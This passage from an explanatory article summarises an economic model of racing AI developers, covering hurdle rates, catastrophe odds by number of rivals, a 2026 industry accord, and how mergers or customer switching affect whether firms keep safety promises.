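*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a developer's chance of winning. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, this hurdle would be just *r*. It is higher in a race because each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates and hopes to take the prize from the others.

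The next table shows the results for the period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

| Developers | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
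| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

*Figures from Gan. The row for one developer uses his results for a common rule, because the two cases have the same solution in his model.*

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three developers use half their computing power on capability. If the chance started at 25 percent instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent. He also assumes at first that adding developers doesn't itself add danger. If each new developer does add danger, those already racing may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in his examples.

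The models differ on how much one developer can achieve by promising to go slowly. According to the University of Chicago Harris School's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's baseline, rivals would not respond to a slight slowdown. If one of three developers cut its capability research to the level a common rule would set, the others would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule binding all three.

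Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. He concludes that it would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led to more safety work, although the developers in his model respond to safer conditions by racing harder.

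The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises similar concerns. The 2025 edition warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to invest less in managing risks. It also treated market concentration as a risk in itself, because a fault in one of a few dominant models could affect many sectors at once. The 2026 edition warned that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management, and that they have incentives to withhold important information.

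### Why a slower race may not mean stronger discipline

Breaking a safety promise can help a developer get ahead of its rivals even if customers never find out, but customers who do find out might leave. Gan's model cannot capture the risk of losing customers, because it leaves out the revenue that developers earn from them during the race. A merger between rivals could therefore slow the race but also make it harder for customers to punish the remaining firm by leaving.

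Suppose the developer in the starting case merges with all its rivals. Before the merger, it gained $190 million by skipping the test, including the better chance of winning the $3 billion prize, and lost $120 million in future profit. After the merger, it wins the prize whether or not it runs the test, so skipping the test saves only $40 million. But customers who distrust it also have no rival to switch to. If that raises *B* from $70 million to $95 million, the future loss falls to $20 million, which is less than the $40 million saved, and the developer still skips the test. If *B* rises only to $85 million, the loss is $60 million, and the merger makes the developer keep its promise.

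A lone developer would also bear the whole risk of destroying its own business, which is why it moves so slowly in Gan's model. That risk won't make it careful if its managers underestimate the danger. It also gives the developer no reason to keep promises it could break without threatening the business, such as a promise not to train on customers' data.

Making it easier for customers to switch developers could both slow the race and help customers punish a broken promise. Gan suggests that arriving first may not settle which developer leads if customers can switch to a later model. In his baseline with three developers, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers the share of computing power spent on capability from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling the effect raises those figures to 95 and 81 percent. Gan does not model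 switching costs directly, so these results apply only if lower switching costs reduce the advantage of being first.
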